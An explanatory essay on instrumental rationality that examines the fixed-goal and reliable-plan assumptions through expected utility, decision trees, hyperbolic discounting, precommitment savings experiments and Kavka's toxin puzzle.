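# Instrumental rationality and its assumptions of fixed goals and reliable plans

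## The standard model and its two assumptions

Instrumental rationality is rationality in taking means to one's ends. *Instrumental Rationality*, by the philosopher Jonathan Way, gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. They are instrumentally rational if they stop buying cigarettes but not if they take no step towards quitting, whether or not quitting is a good end. Decision theorists' standard formal model of this kind of rationality is the expected-utility maximiser, an agent that assigns a number to each possible outcome and a probability to each possible state of the world, then picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average.

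The model needs nothing more for a single choice, but for a series of choices, even one as short as a journey planned the night before, its users usually add two assumptions. The fixed-goal assumption is that the agent judges its options by the same goals at every time. The reliable-plan assumption is that the agent will later do what it now plans, unless it gets evidence the plan did not allow for. Neither follows from the idea of taking means to ends alone. Users of the model stipulate the fixed-goal assumption, but the reliable-plan assumption can be proved under five conditions.

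### From Hume to the means-end principle

David Hume wrote in the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that "reason is and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Passions, which for Hume include desires and aversions, supply our ends, and we use reason to find the facts that bear on reaching them. He even held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Philosophers now use "Humean" for the view that rationality in action is only instrumental.

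Hume probably did not hold that view. Niko Kolodny and John Brunero, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), point out that when someone chooses a useless means, Hume blamed the belief behind the choice, not the choice itself. For example, a driver might stay on a northbound road because he falsely believes it leads to Memphis. On Hume's account, the belief is unreasonable, but the intention to stay on the road is neither reasonable nor unreasonable, because an intention does not represent anything and so cannot be false. Many interpreters conclude that Hume was a sceptic about all practical reason, including instrumental reason.

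That account misses clear cases. John Broome's example is a man who knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through the open window. He intends to live, yet he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. He has no false belief. The Memphis driver is wrong about the road but still coherent. So the fault in instrumental irrationality seems to lie in how a person's intentions and beliefs fit together. Kant comes closer with his formula that whoever wills an end also wills, so far as reason governs him, the means indispensably necessary to it. But "wills" has to mean something like "intends", since a person can go on wanting a BMW without intending to take the sort of job that would pay for one. The means also have to be those the person *believes* necessary, since ignoring a means one has never heard of is not incoherent.

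The resulting means-end principle requires an agent to intend the means she believes necessary to an end she intends. According to Kolodny and Brunero, an agent violates it if she intends at a time *t* to do E, believes at *t* that she will do E only if she intends at *t* to do M, and does not intend at *t* to do M. The means must be necessary and not merely sufficient, because someone bound for Alaska who refuses to fly may simply prefer the boat. The agent must also believe that *intending* the means is necessary, because a dentist who will cause pain in pulling a tooth need not intend the pain, though she must intend to use her instruments.

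The repeated "at *t*" deals with a third case. A new doctoral student intends to earn her degree and knows that, years from now, she will have to intend to submit the final paperwork, but she has not yet formed that intention. She is not obviously incoherent, because she may trust that she will form it when the time comes. This trust is a small instance of the reliable-plan assumption, and the means-end principle does not justify it.

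The instrumental principle also gives no grounds for expecting a person to keep her end. In *Structural Rationality*, Benjamin Kiesewetter and Worsnip explain that the irrationality lies in a combination of attitudes, such as intending to shop for groceries today, believing that this requires getting on the bike now, and not intending to get on the bike. We can recognize that these attitudes clash without judging whether the groceries are worth the ride. Kant's examples were a doctor set on a cure and a poisoner set on a death, and each is incoherent in the same way if he neglects the means. Philosophers dispute whether the principle requires a person to take the means as long as she has the end (the narrow-scope reading) or only to avoid the clash, which she could also do by dropping the end (the wide-scope reading). Neither reading requires her to have the same end tomorrow.

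### Expected utility

The means-end principle is little help to someone whose ends compete or whose means may fail. Way describes a writer who wants to finish a paper tonight but also wants to see a film on its last showing. She will fail to take the means to one of these ends. This is not irrational, though it would be irrational to *intend* both. She needs a way to weigh what she wants and, if the outcomes are uncertain, a way to weigh the risks as well.

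In the oldest account, Pascal argued that the rational choice is the one with the highest expected winnings, calculated by multiplying each possible sum of money by its probability and adding the results. According to *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*, the first important correction came from Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli, who noticed that an extra dollar does less for a millionaire than for a homeless person. They proposed averaging utility instead of money, and by utility they meant something like a person's overall well-being. In the modern account, a utility function is only a set of numbers, assigned to outcomes, that represent how strongly the agent prefers them, whether those preferences are selfish or altruistic.

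Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson explain where the numbers come from in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). They start with an agent who can compare any two options and whose comparisons never run in a circle. If there are finitely many options, the agent can list them from worst to best, and any numbers that rise along the list will represent the order. But an order is not enough for decisions under risk. Suppose one gamble gives even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5. Renumbering the best outcome from 5 to 10 leaves the order of the four outcomes unchanged but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which puts it ahead of the first.

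So the numbers have to measure distances between outcomes too, and we can measure these using gambles. Suppose someone ranks three holidays, with Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she does not care which she gets. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale. Bangkok therefore gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. Both scales carry the same information because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

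With utilities on such a scale, the expected utility of an act A is its average utility over the possible states of the world s₁, s₂ and so on, each weighted by the agent's probability for it:

EU(A) = P(s₁) × u(A, s₁) + P(s₂) × u(A, s₂) + …

The model's rule is to choose an act for which no alternative has a higher expected utility. Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* cautions that the agent does not have to run the rule as a procedure, or even have the concept of expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences over lotteries satisfy a short list of axioms chooses *as if* she maximised expected utility.

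This becomes a model of instrumental rationality when the utility function is read as expressing the agent's ends, whatever they are. Maximising its expected value then "sounds like a natural requirement of instrumental rationality", as Johanna Thoma puts it in a 2019 handbook chapter. Sergio Tenenbaum, in *Rational Powers in Action II*, contrasts the older picture, in which a person makes batter for the sake of making a cake, with decision theory, which replaces the pursuit of an end with a comparison the agent makes at a moment. Someone who spends an afternoon making a cake has that end the whole time, but a preference ordering describes the agent's preferences at one moment. The construction with the three holidays gives this agent's utilities on the day of asking, and no axiom about lotteries fixes what they will be next week. Using one utility function for the whole week therefore requires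 the further assumption that the utilities stay the same.

### A tree, a plan and a strike

Decision theorists draw a series of choices as a decision tree. The tree starts from a single point and branches at each choice the agent makes and each event outside the agent's control, and each path ends in an outcome with a utility. A plan is a choice made now about what to do at each later point, depending on what the agent has learned by then. For example, "take the train if it is running, otherwise the coach" is a plan, but "take the train" hardly counts as one because it doesn't cover what to do if the train isn't running.

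Suppose a traveller knows the night before a trip that the railway workers may strike the next day. She puts the probability of no strike at 0.7, and she will hear the news at breakfast, before she has to leave. Choosing the train is worth 10 to her if it runs and 0 if there is a strike. The coach is slower and worth 6 either way, and she has four plans to choose from.

| Plan | If no strike (0.7) | If strike (0.3) | Expected utility |
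|---|---|---|---|
| Train if it runs, otherwise coach | 10 | 6 | 7 + 1.8 = 8.8 |
| Train whatever happens | 10 | 0 | 7 + 0 = 7 |
| Coach whatever happens | 6 | 6 | 4.2 + 1.8 = 6 |
| Coach if no strike, train if strike | 6 | 0 | 4.2 + 0 = 4.2 |

Anyone would have picked the best plan without arithmetic. When she hears at breakfast that there is a strike, the plan is to choose the coach, worth 6, over the platform, worth 0. She would choose the coach even without the plan, so she needs neither willpower nor a promise to her sister to keep to it.

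This holds for other numbers too, because a plan's expected utility is a sum with one term for each branch, and each term depends only on what the plan has her do in that branch. Replacing a worse choice with a better one in some branch raises that term and leaves the others unchanged, so the whole plan improves. Swapping the platform for the coach in the strike branch adds 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, which is the difference between 7 and 8.8. The best plan therefore contains the best choice in every branch that has any chance of occurring. If she learns that there is a strike, the other term drops out and the strike's probability rises from 0.3 to 1. This multiplies the value of every option in that branch by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same.

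The argument also works when the news is unreliable, provided the agent updates by conditional probability. The probability of a state given some evidence is the probability of both divided by the probability of the evidence. Suppose the only news the traveller may get at breakfast is a rumour that circulates before 90% of strikes and on 20% of strike-free days. The chance of hearing it is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, and the probability of a strike given the rumour is 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66. The train is then worth about 3.4, so she should take the coach. If she hears nothing, the probability of a strike falls to about 0.05 and the train is worth about 9.5. The plan "coach if I hear the rumour, otherwise train" is worth about 8.1, which is less than with firm news but more than the 7 she could get with no news. She will make the same comparisons at breakfast, so she will again do as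 she planned.

She might not if she updated in some other way. A traveller who ignores every rumour will still put the chance of a strike at 0.3, and will board the train even though she had planned to take the coach. Brian Skyrms has shown that an agent who plans to update by any rule that conflicts with conditional probability, and who foresees her own later choices, will accept a sure loss in some specially contrived series of decisions. Updating by conditional probability is therefore part of the standard model.

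The traveller is dynamically consistent, which means that the plan that looks best to her at the start still looks best at each later point it reaches. (Peter Hammond argued in the other direction, from dynamic consistency to expected utility.) For such an agent, the reliable-plan assumption seems to require only that she will choose what she judges best at the time, because the plan already forecasts that choice correctly. The plan therefore has no effect on what she does at breakfast, and she would still take the coach if she had forgotten it overnight.

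### A change of goal and a change of means

When the traveller hears the rumour and gives up the train for the coach, the model can represent her change of mind as a change in her probabilities, while her utilities remain 10, 6 and 0. She never pursued catching the train for its own sake, although people often call this kind of thing a goal ("her goal was to catch the 8.15"). In the model, her goals change only when her utilities change, as when she wakes up no longer caring whether she arrives.

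She may also drop the plan because of news of a kind she never considered, such as a neighbour turning up at breakfast to offer a lift, and the reliable-plan assumption allows this. Steele and Stefánsson discuss such cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy under the heading of unawareness. Expected utility theory starts from a given list of possible states and outcomes, and they say it is an open problem how a rational agent should revise its probabilities when the list grows. But a traveller who accepts the lift because it gets her there sooner still has the same goal as the night before.

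The two kinds of change are harder to distinguish than they seem, because the distinction depends largely on how one describes the outcomes. Suppose the traveller expects to wake up queasy. A coach ride with a queasy stomach is a different outcome from a coach ride without one, and tonight she can give it its own low utility, so one utility function covers both evening and morning. Suppose instead that by morning she will have come to think coaches beneath her and would rather stand on the platform. Tonight she regards that attitude as snobbery and gives it no weight. No single function covers both times, because the coach has the higher utility tonight and the platform has the higher utility tomorrow. The two cases differ in whether the traveller gives weight tonight to her later attitude.

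One could also write the snobbery into the outcomes. Broome recommends this sort of redescription when an agent appears to break the axioms for a good reason. Steele and Stefánsson worry that a theorist could use the same move to explain away any violation. That worry applies fully here, because if every change in what an agent wants can be described as a change in its circumstances, no agent ever changes its goals and the fixed-goal assumption is trivially true. The assumption has content only if redescription is limited, and the natural limit is the traveller's own present judgement of what matters.

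### The five conditions

The short proof that the best plan contains the best choice in each branch uses five conditions.

1. The same utilities at every time. This is the fixed-goal assumption again. The evening's sum and the breakfast comparison agree because both use 10, 6 and 0, and the snob's do not agree because hers have changed overnight.

2. Outcomes that depend on what the agent does and not on what it intended. Every number in the tree belongs to a path of events and actions. Suppose someone paid the traveller tonight for sincerely intending to stand on the platform in the event of a strike. The payment would belong to the plan and to no action in it. Swapping the platform for the coach would then cost her money tonight, although at breakfast, with the money already in her purse, the coach would still be the better choice.

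3. Options that the agent ranks completely and without cycles. The proof speaks of "the best choice" in each branch, and there may be no such thing.

4. Value that adds up across branches. The coach contributed 1.8 to the plan regardless of what the traveller would have got had there been no strike. Someone who minds the coach more *because* the train might have run does not value plans in this way, and neither do people with certain attitudes to risk. Steele and Stefánsson's term for the condition is separability.

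5. Thinking that costs nothing and reveals nothing. The traveller compared four plans in no time and at no expense. She also had nothing left to find out by reflection. Had she worked out only at breakfast, from a timetable she had owned for weeks, that the coach arrives after her meeting, she would have abandoned the plan without any new evidence from outside.

The ranking condition has the longest history of arguments in its favor. The standard argument against cycles is the money pump, which Chrisoula Andreou's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates with computers. Alex prefers type A to type B, type B to type C, and type C to type A, in each case by enough to pay a dollar for the exchange. He starts with a type C and a hundred dollars. After three trades, each of which he welcomed, he has a type C and ninety-seven dollars. This is a fairly good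 reason to think that something is wrong with acting on cyclical preferences, though it doesn't show that people lack them.

Completeness is harder to defend. An agent might be unable to say whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty, and be no less rational for it. Many philosophers accept this, and most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that the agent *could* fill in such gaps without breaking the other rules. But the gaps matter when an agent makes a series of choices. In an example from Broome, which Andreou retells, God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose that obeying God and saving Isaac are values too different for either to outweigh the other. Then Abraham may reasonably set out for the mountain and just as reasonably turn back when he reaches the foot of it. Although his goals have not changed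 and he has learned nothing new, the two choices together leave him worse off than if he had stayed at home, because Isaac is saved either way but the journey has destroyed the boy's trust in him.

On the effort of thinking, Tenenbaum gives the example of a commuter who spaces out on the subway until his stop. Throughout the ride he could have graded a paper, read a novel or weighed the merits of a slightly better seat. By the standard of expected utility, he risked falling short of the ideal each time he failed to consider one of these options, and he did fall short if any of them was better. Tenenbaum finds this absurd, because the man was trying to get to work and did. A defender of the model can reply that it describes an ideal, which people with limited minds approximate by rules of thumb. That is a fair defense of the ideal, but it doesn't assure us that an agent living by rules of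 thumb will do tomorrow what it planned today.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Decision theorists distinguish three ways an agent can respond when the plan that looks best now will not look best later.

An agent chooses naively when it starts on the plan that looks best now without asking whether it will follow that plan to the end. It treats every path through the decision tree as open to it.

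An agent that uses sophisticated choice predicts its later choices and picks the best option given those predictions. It reasons backwards from the end of the decision tree and rules out any path it would not complete.

Resolute choice means adopting the best plan and following it because one adopted it, even when one would otherwise now choose differently.

The strike traveller will end up on the same coach whichever of the three types they are, but for Ulysses the type affects the outcome. He has to sail past the island of the sirens, whose song makes sailors want to stay for ever. Before the voyage, he would most like to sail past unbound and get home. His second choice is to get home after the humiliation of having his crew tie him to the mast, and his last is to stay on the island. A naive Ulysses doesn't order the crew to tie him up, because the best path on the tree starts that way,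 and he ends up staying on the island. A sophisticated Ulysses sees that he will not follow the path "sail unbound, then go home", so he compares the other two and has himself tied up. This is precommitment, which means acting now to remove or penalise an option one expects to choose later.

Being tied to the mast is the best Ulysses can do given what he foresees, but it is only his second choice. A resolute agent in his position would hope to get the first choice by sailing unbound and keeping course because that was the plan. Defenders of resolute choice mostly have in mind cases where no song transforms the agent's desires, but Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the advice makes sense even in those cases. If an agent prefers, all things considered, to do something else, it is unclear what choosing the plan would mean. If the agent cares about sticking to its earlier decisions, that concern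 belongs in the utilities of the outcomes, and following the plan is then what it prefers. Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen have each defended the contrary view that adopting a plan can change what it is rational to do even when it changes none of the payoffs.

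## Preferences that reverse as a reward comes near

The strike traveller keeps to her plan because her utilities at breakfast are the same as the night before. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) describes a consumer who abandons his plan even though his future desires and means turn out exactly as he expected. He has a fixed stock to use up over some period and chooses the schedule of consumption that he now ranks highest, but he is free to reconsider later. Strotz concluded that in general he will not keep to the schedule, because he gives less weight to satisfactions the further off they are, and every day that passes brings them closer.

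Economists call it discounting when a person gives a reward less weight because it is further off. A person may also care about the date of a pleasure for other reasons. Strotz's example is a man who will have champagne on 26 September. If the date matters to him because it is his birthday, he gives the champagne the same weight in March as in August. But it may also matter more to him in August because it is nearer, and only this effect of distance can upset a plan.

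### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

Let V be the value today of a reward of size A that will arrive after a delay of D days. An exponential discounter multiplies the reward by the same fraction, δ, for every day of delay:

V = A × δ^D

A hyperbolic discounter divides it by a number that grows with the delay:

V = A / (1 + kD)

The larger k is, the more steeply the value falls. Suppose an agent with k = 0.2 can have either 50 on day 10 or 100 on day 20.

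| Viewed from | Value of 50 on day 10 | Value of 100 on day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 50 / 3 = 16.7 | 100 / 5 = 20 |
| Day 5 | 50 / 2 = 25 | 100 / 4 = 25 |
| Day 10 | 50 / 1 = 50 | 100 / 3 = 33.3 |

On day 0 he prefers to wait for the 100. On day 5 he is indifferent, and on day 10, when the 50 is available, he values it 1.5 times as much as the 100.

His preference reverses because the ten extra days of waiting reduce the value of the 100 by a larger fraction when they start immediately. The 100 is twice as large as the 50, so he prefers it if the extra wait removes less than half its value. Judged from day 0, the extra wait removes 40%, since he divides by 5 instead of 3. Judged from day 10, it removes two thirds, since he divides by 3 instead of 1.

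For an exponential discounter, the extra ten days always multiply the value by δ^10, whenever they start. With δ = 0.95 that is about 0.6, so he values the two rewards at 29.9 and 35.8 on day 0 and at 50 and 59.9 on day 10, and he waits. With δ = 0.9 it is about 0.35. He then prefers the 50 on day 0 (17.4 against 12.2) and still prefers it on day 10 (50 against 34.9). In general, on any day t up to day 10, the value of the smaller reward divided by the value of the larger is

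50 × δ^(10 − t) / (100 × δ^(20 − t)) = 1 / (2 × δ^10)

and t has dropped out. An exponential discounter can therefore be extremely impatient and never change his mind.

Strotz also proved the converse, that *only* exponential discounting prevents these reversals. For an agent's ranking never to reverse, whatever the sizes of the rewards, each extra day of waiting must reduce a reward's value to the same fraction δ of what it was, whether that day is tomorrow or a year away. A delay of D days therefore reduces the value to δ^D of the original. In Strotz's example, someone who decides in 1956 how to divide his consumption between 1957 and 1958 will keep to that division in 1957 if the relative importance of the two years to him hasn't changed.

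The hyperbolic agent's goals count as changing, even though he uses one formula throughout and k is always 0.2, because the fixed-goal assumption is about the utilities of outcomes. He ranks "50 on day 10" and "100 on day 20" one way on day 0 and the other way on day 10. Because these are the same two outcomes on both days, we can't remove the conflict by describing them more fully, as we could with the traveller's queasy stomach. Strotz wrote of his consumer that "to-day he is a different person with a new discount function", namely the old function moved forward in time.

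Psychologists have found evidence of such reversals in people and other animals, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Strotz had no experiments to cite, but he supposed that most of us are born with discount functions that overvalue the near future. He mentioned people who resolve to start saving next month or to give up smoking after the weekend. He also thought this tendency explained why the United States Army let volunteers start a furlough on the day they enlisted, which would attract men who wanted to be in the army but not immediately.

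### Three agents and the same two rewards

A naive agent plans on day 0 to wait for the 100 and then takes the 50 on day 10. He may do this every month. The encyclopedia's example is a woman who wants to save for a decent retirement but, each time she could put money aside, prefers to spend it on one more trivial indulgence first.

A sophisticated agent foresees this, but if he can do nothing before day 10, he too takes the 50. His foresight makes a difference only if he has an earlier choice to make. Suppose someone offers each agent 18 on day 0 to give up both later rewards. The naive agent refuses because he expects to get the 100, which he values at 20, and he ends up with the 50, which was worth only 16.7 to him on day 0. The sophisticated agent compares 18 with 16.7 and accepts. Strotz called this strategy consistent planning. The sophisticated agent takes the 18 only because he doesn't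 trust himself to wait, though an onlooker might think him the more impatient of the two.

The resolute agent refuses the 18. On day 10 he turns down a reward he now values at 50 for one he values at 33.3, and so he gets the 100 that all three agents ranked highest on day 0. Strotz thought it irrational to keep to a plan merely because it had once been the best one, although he saw nothing irrational in the reversal itself, provided the agent allows for it. A defender of resolute choice might reply that the agent should not have reopened the question on day 10.

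Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, tried to find out which of these agents people resemble. They gave 50 students at the University of York a series of gambles, so the inconsistency came from attitudes to risk rather than delay. Suppose a student prefers £30 for certain to an 80% chance of £50, but prefers a 20% chance of £50 to a 25% chance of £30. Now suppose she reaches the first choice only if she survives a preliminary lottery, with a 25% chance of survival. Before the lottery, her options are equivalent to the second pair, so she plans to gamble on the £50, but if she survives she will prefer the certain £30. (For her, value does not add up across branches, so the separability condition fails.) She can also leave at the start with a slightly improved version of the 25% chance of £30. A naive student enters the lottery and, if she survives, takes the £30.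 A resolute student enters and, if she survives, gambles as planned. A sophisticated student leaves at the start.

Each student made choices in 12 decision trees and bid for the right to play each one. In such experiments, people who are asked the same question twice give different answers about 25–35% of the time, so one choice is weak evidence of a person's type. Hey and Lotito therefore fitted a statistical model of each type to all 24 of a student's responses and picked the type that fitted best. They classified most students as naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few as sophisticated.

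*Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (Hey and Panaccione, 2009) reports a later experiment that found a different mixture. People made two successive decisions about how to allocate a sum of money, with a chance event in between. Hey and Panaccione classified the majority as resolute, a significant minority as sophisticated, and few as naive. Both experiments suggest that resolute behaviour is common, which counts against the view that it is impossible. But Hey and Lotito's model counts a student as resolute if her choices fit the values she gave the gambles at the start, even if she never reconsidered her preferences and so never had to overcome a contrary one.

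### Ulysses and the locked account

The sophisticated agent can get the 100 if he can give up the 50 in advance, for example by signing a contract on day 0 that leaves him only the later reward. The contract raises the day-0 value of the reward he expects from 16.7 to 20, so he would pay up to 3.3 for it then. He has to sign before day 5, because after that he prefers the 50. The naive agent would not pay for the contract, since he believes he will wait anyway.

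Ulysses makes this bargain with his crew in the lines of the *Odyssey* that open Strotz's paper, telling them to bind him and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz's consumer changes his mind simply because time passes, without hearing any song, but like Ulysses he has to make his later wishes ineffective. Strotz saw the same strategy in people who joined Christmas Clubs, which were savings schemes with poor returns. He used it himself by having his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used.

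Precommitment gets the plan carried out, but the agent would not have carried it out unaided. Unlike the traveller at breakfast, Ulysses no longer agrees with his plan when the time comes, and he passes the island only because he cannot move. The reliable-plan assumption therefore holds for Ulysses only with the help of a rope and an obedient crew, and a prediction of his voyage based on his preferences alone will be wrong.

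Precommitment also stops people from changing course when they have a good reason to. Ulysses could not have acted on evidence his plan did not allow for while he was tied to the mast. Strotz thought this was why precommitment is not more common, since people who are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities will give something up to keep their options open.

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006) describes a savings account intended to allow for these reversals through precommitment. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin designed it with the Green Bank of Caraga, a rural bank on the island of Mindanao in the Philippines. The client chose a date or a target amount and could not withdraw money before reaching it. The bank made exceptions for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, but required a hospital bill, a death certificate or an official's papers as proof. The account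 paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction was all a client gained by choosing it.

The researchers first surveyed 1,777 current and former clients. They asked whether each person would prefer 200 pesos now or 300 in a month, and later in the interview whether they would prefer 200 pesos in six months or 300 in seven. About 27.5% were more impatient about the near pair than the distant one, but 19.8% were more impatient about the distant pair. The answers don't prove that anyone's ranking reverses as time passes. A person short of money this month might choose the 200 now and the 300 in seven months, and never change her mind about either choice. As with the birthday champagne, a particular date would matter to her. She would have no use for a lock on her savings, so the researchers looked at who wanted one.

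They offered the account to 710 clients selected at random, and 202 of them (28.4%) opened one. Women whose answers showed the hyperbolic pattern were significantly more likely to open one. The effect was similar among men but not statistically significant. If everyone expects to follow their own plans, it is hard to explain why people would choose restrictions for no extra return. However, some clients may have wanted to keep their money away from relatives, a motive the researchers could not fully rule out.

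The effect on savings is less clear. After twelve months, the average balance of clients offered the account had risen by 411 pesos (about 8 dollars) more than that of a control group. The difference was about 81% of the average balance before the trial, but it was significant only at the 10% level. Another group had received a similar visit encouraging them to save, but no offer of the account. The average gain over this group was not distinguishable from zero, although clients offered the account were 5.6 percentage points more likely to have increased their balance at all. The account restricted withdrawals but did not oblige most clients who opened one to deposit more, and half of them never added to the opening deposit of 100 pesos.

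A stronger commitment can harm clients who misjudge how strong it has to be. In another Philippine trial, with 913 people, the economist Anett John tested an account in which clients promised regular instalments and chose their own penalty for defaulting. Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails* reports that 27% of those offered this account took it, compared with 42% for an account that only restricted withdrawals. The instalment account raised savings substantially on average, but 55% of those who took it defaulted and lost money. John suggests that many of them knew they had a self-control problem but underestimated it, and so chose penalties that were too low.

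For example, suppose the agent with k = 0.2 believes that his k is 0.15. He predicts that on day 10 he will value the 100 at 40, so a penalty of 12 for taking the 50 looks sufficient, since it would leave him with only 38. When the day comes, he values the 100 at only 33.3, so he takes the 50, pays the 12 and ends up with 12 less than if he had never signed.

### How large is present bias?

An agent who refuses on day 10 to wait ten days for twice the money is an extreme case. To measure how far people favour the present, economists often use a simpler formula than the hyperbolic one. It discounts exponentially but also multiplies everything that isn't immediate by a further number, β:

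U = u(x₀) + β × [δ × u(x₁) + δ² × u(x₂) + …]

Here u(x₀) is the utility of what one gets now, and the later terms are for later periods. If β is 1, there is no present bias and the formula is purely exponential. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) combined 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. In all the experiments, people divided money or work between an earlier and a later date at various interest rates.

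The estimated overall average was about 0.95. It was 0.98 for money, not statistically distinguishable from 1, and 0.88 for tedious work. Imai and colleagues also found modest signs that researchers selectively report estimates below 1. After correcting for this, their estimates were close to 1 for money and between 0.90 and 0.93 for work. The work estimates are probably the better guide, because the theory is about when people enjoy or endure something, and someone who receives money today may not spend it until next month.

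A β of 0.95 causes few reversals. If we ignore δ and treat utility as proportional to money, a person with this β will give up 100 today only for more than about 105 next month. If both payments are still a year away, she will wait for anything over 100. Her ranking therefore reverses only when the later payment is between 100 and about 105. With a β of 0.88, the range extends to about 114. Both values of β are averages over studies that vary widely, and they don't rule out that some people need to commit themselves in advance. But they suggest that the fixed-goal assumption is a fairly good approximation for many choices about money.

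### Which preference has authority?

On day 10 the agent prefers the 50, and it isn't obvious why his preference on day 0 should count for more. Taking the 50 is instrumentally rational given his ends at the time, even though it departs from his earlier plan. From his point of view on day 10, the contract he signed on day 0 is like an obstacle imposed by someone else.

Strotz took this objection seriously. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers who share an estate. The oldest brother distributes each year's income, and they all know that the oldest will die each year. The brother in charge could bind his successors with an irrevocable trust, or be especially generous to his favourites while he still has the power. Strotz saw no neutral standpoint from which to say whose wishes should prevail, and concluded that the ethical questions about choice over time were unanswered and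 perhaps unanswerable.

In practice he was less sceptical. He would have trusted Mr Smith to decide in the 1950s how to divide his resources between the Mr Smith of 1960 and the Mr Smith of 1970, provided the arrangement did not start for a couple of years. He worried about decisions in which someone gains something immediately but is worse off for it later. In effect, he trusted a preference when neither reward was close. Our agent prefers the 100 until day 5, and prefers the 50 only for the last five days before it arrives. But the number of days the agent holds a preference is not an argument for it, and he could say that the 50 only looks small from far away.

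A better reply appeals to something he cares about on both days. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andreou judges a series of choices by the agent's "large-scale, ongoing concerns". The woman who keeps putting off her retirement savings still wants a decent retirement on the days when she spends the money. We can therefore criticise her spending by appeal to an end she has at the time, without giving her earlier self authority over her later one. Some evidence for such a concern comes from the Green Bank's clients. By the end of the first year, 110 of the accounts with a chosen date had reached it, and the clients left the money in all but one. Inertia could also explain this, and many of the accounts held very little.

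The reply does not favour a preference merely because it came earlier. A father may resolve every month to work on his daughter's birthday and then relent that morning. If he cares about her throughout, his preference on the day probably serves that concern better. The reply also does not settle the bare choice between 50 and 100, because we cannot tell from two sums and a discount rate what the agent wants the money for. Andreou accepts that someone whose underlying concerns do not persist over time may be unable to avoid inconsistency. A lasting change of values can leave a person in that position.

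When an agent has a lasting concern, the reply supports a version of the fixed-goal assumption, but only if her goal is distinct from her ranking of the options at a given moment. The retirement saver's goal stays the same while her ranking reverses. A utility function that represents only her preferences at the moment of choice leaves that goal out.

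## The toxin puzzle: a good plan with no reason to carry it out

The retirement saver abandons her plan because her ranking of the options changes, but a plan can also fail when the ranking stays the same. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines an eccentric billionaire who shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that you have every reason to trust will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink the toxin, and you will be free to keep it without drinking.

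The contract rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or arranging to forget the relevant facts. It also forbids you to give yourself a separate reason to drink, for example by signing an agreement to donate everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't.

Suppose you would pay 10,000 dollars to avoid a day of the illness. You then have three outcomes to compare.

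| Outcome | Payment | Cost of illness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intend to drink, and drink | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Intend to drink, but don't | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Don't intend to drink, and don't | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At midnight, a plan to drink looks excellent, because it leaves you 990,000 dollars better off than ignoring the offer. By the afternoon, the billionaire has either paid or not paid, and drinking leaves you 10,000 dollars worse off in both cases. If he has paid, you end up with 990,000 if you drink and 1,000,000 if you don't. If he hasn't, you lose 10,000 if you drink and nothing if you don't.

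You rank the three outcomes in the same order at midnight and in the afternoon, so your goals have not changed. You learn only whether the money has arrived, which you expected to learn and which doesn't affect the cost of drinking. Yet the plan that looked best at midnight no longer looks best in the afternoon. The proof that this can't happen assumed that outcomes depend on what the agent does and not on what it intended, but here the payment depends on the intention. Replacing "drink" with "don't drink" saves you 10,000 dollars in the afternoon, but the changed plan earns nothing at midnight.

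### Why you cannot simply intend to drink

You can't reach the second row of the table, which looks like the obvious one to aim for, by planning to intend to drink and then change your mind after midnight. As Kavka points out, someone who plans to change her mind does not intend to drink. At most she intends to intend it. Gritting your teeth at midnight and muttering "I will drink that toxin" over and over doesn't produce an intention either.

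Kavka explains the puzzle by taking an intention to be a disposition to act that is based on reasons for the action, rather than an inner performance or a command to oneself. The million dollars gives you a reason to *intend* to drink the toxin but no reason to *drink* it, and you have a good reason not to. He concludes that we cannot intend whatever we want to, just as we cannot believe whatever we want to. An offer of a million dollars would not make you believe that the moon is square, and Kavka thinks it cannot make you intend something you see no reason to do.

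He allows that you may only have "extreme difficulty" in forming the intention, and not everyone accepts even that. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* describes wide but not universal agreement that an ordinary rational agent could not form it just by deciding to. In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Mele (1992) tries to construct an agent who could win the money. Kavka mentions people who take such pride in keeping promises to themselves that they never release themselves from one. If such a person values her record at more than 10,000 dollars, she has a reason to drink and can win easily. But her utilities differ from those in the table, so her case avoids the puzzle without solving it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andreou suggests that many of us might also form the intention by dwelling on a superstitious fear that keeping the money without drinking would bring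 bad luck.

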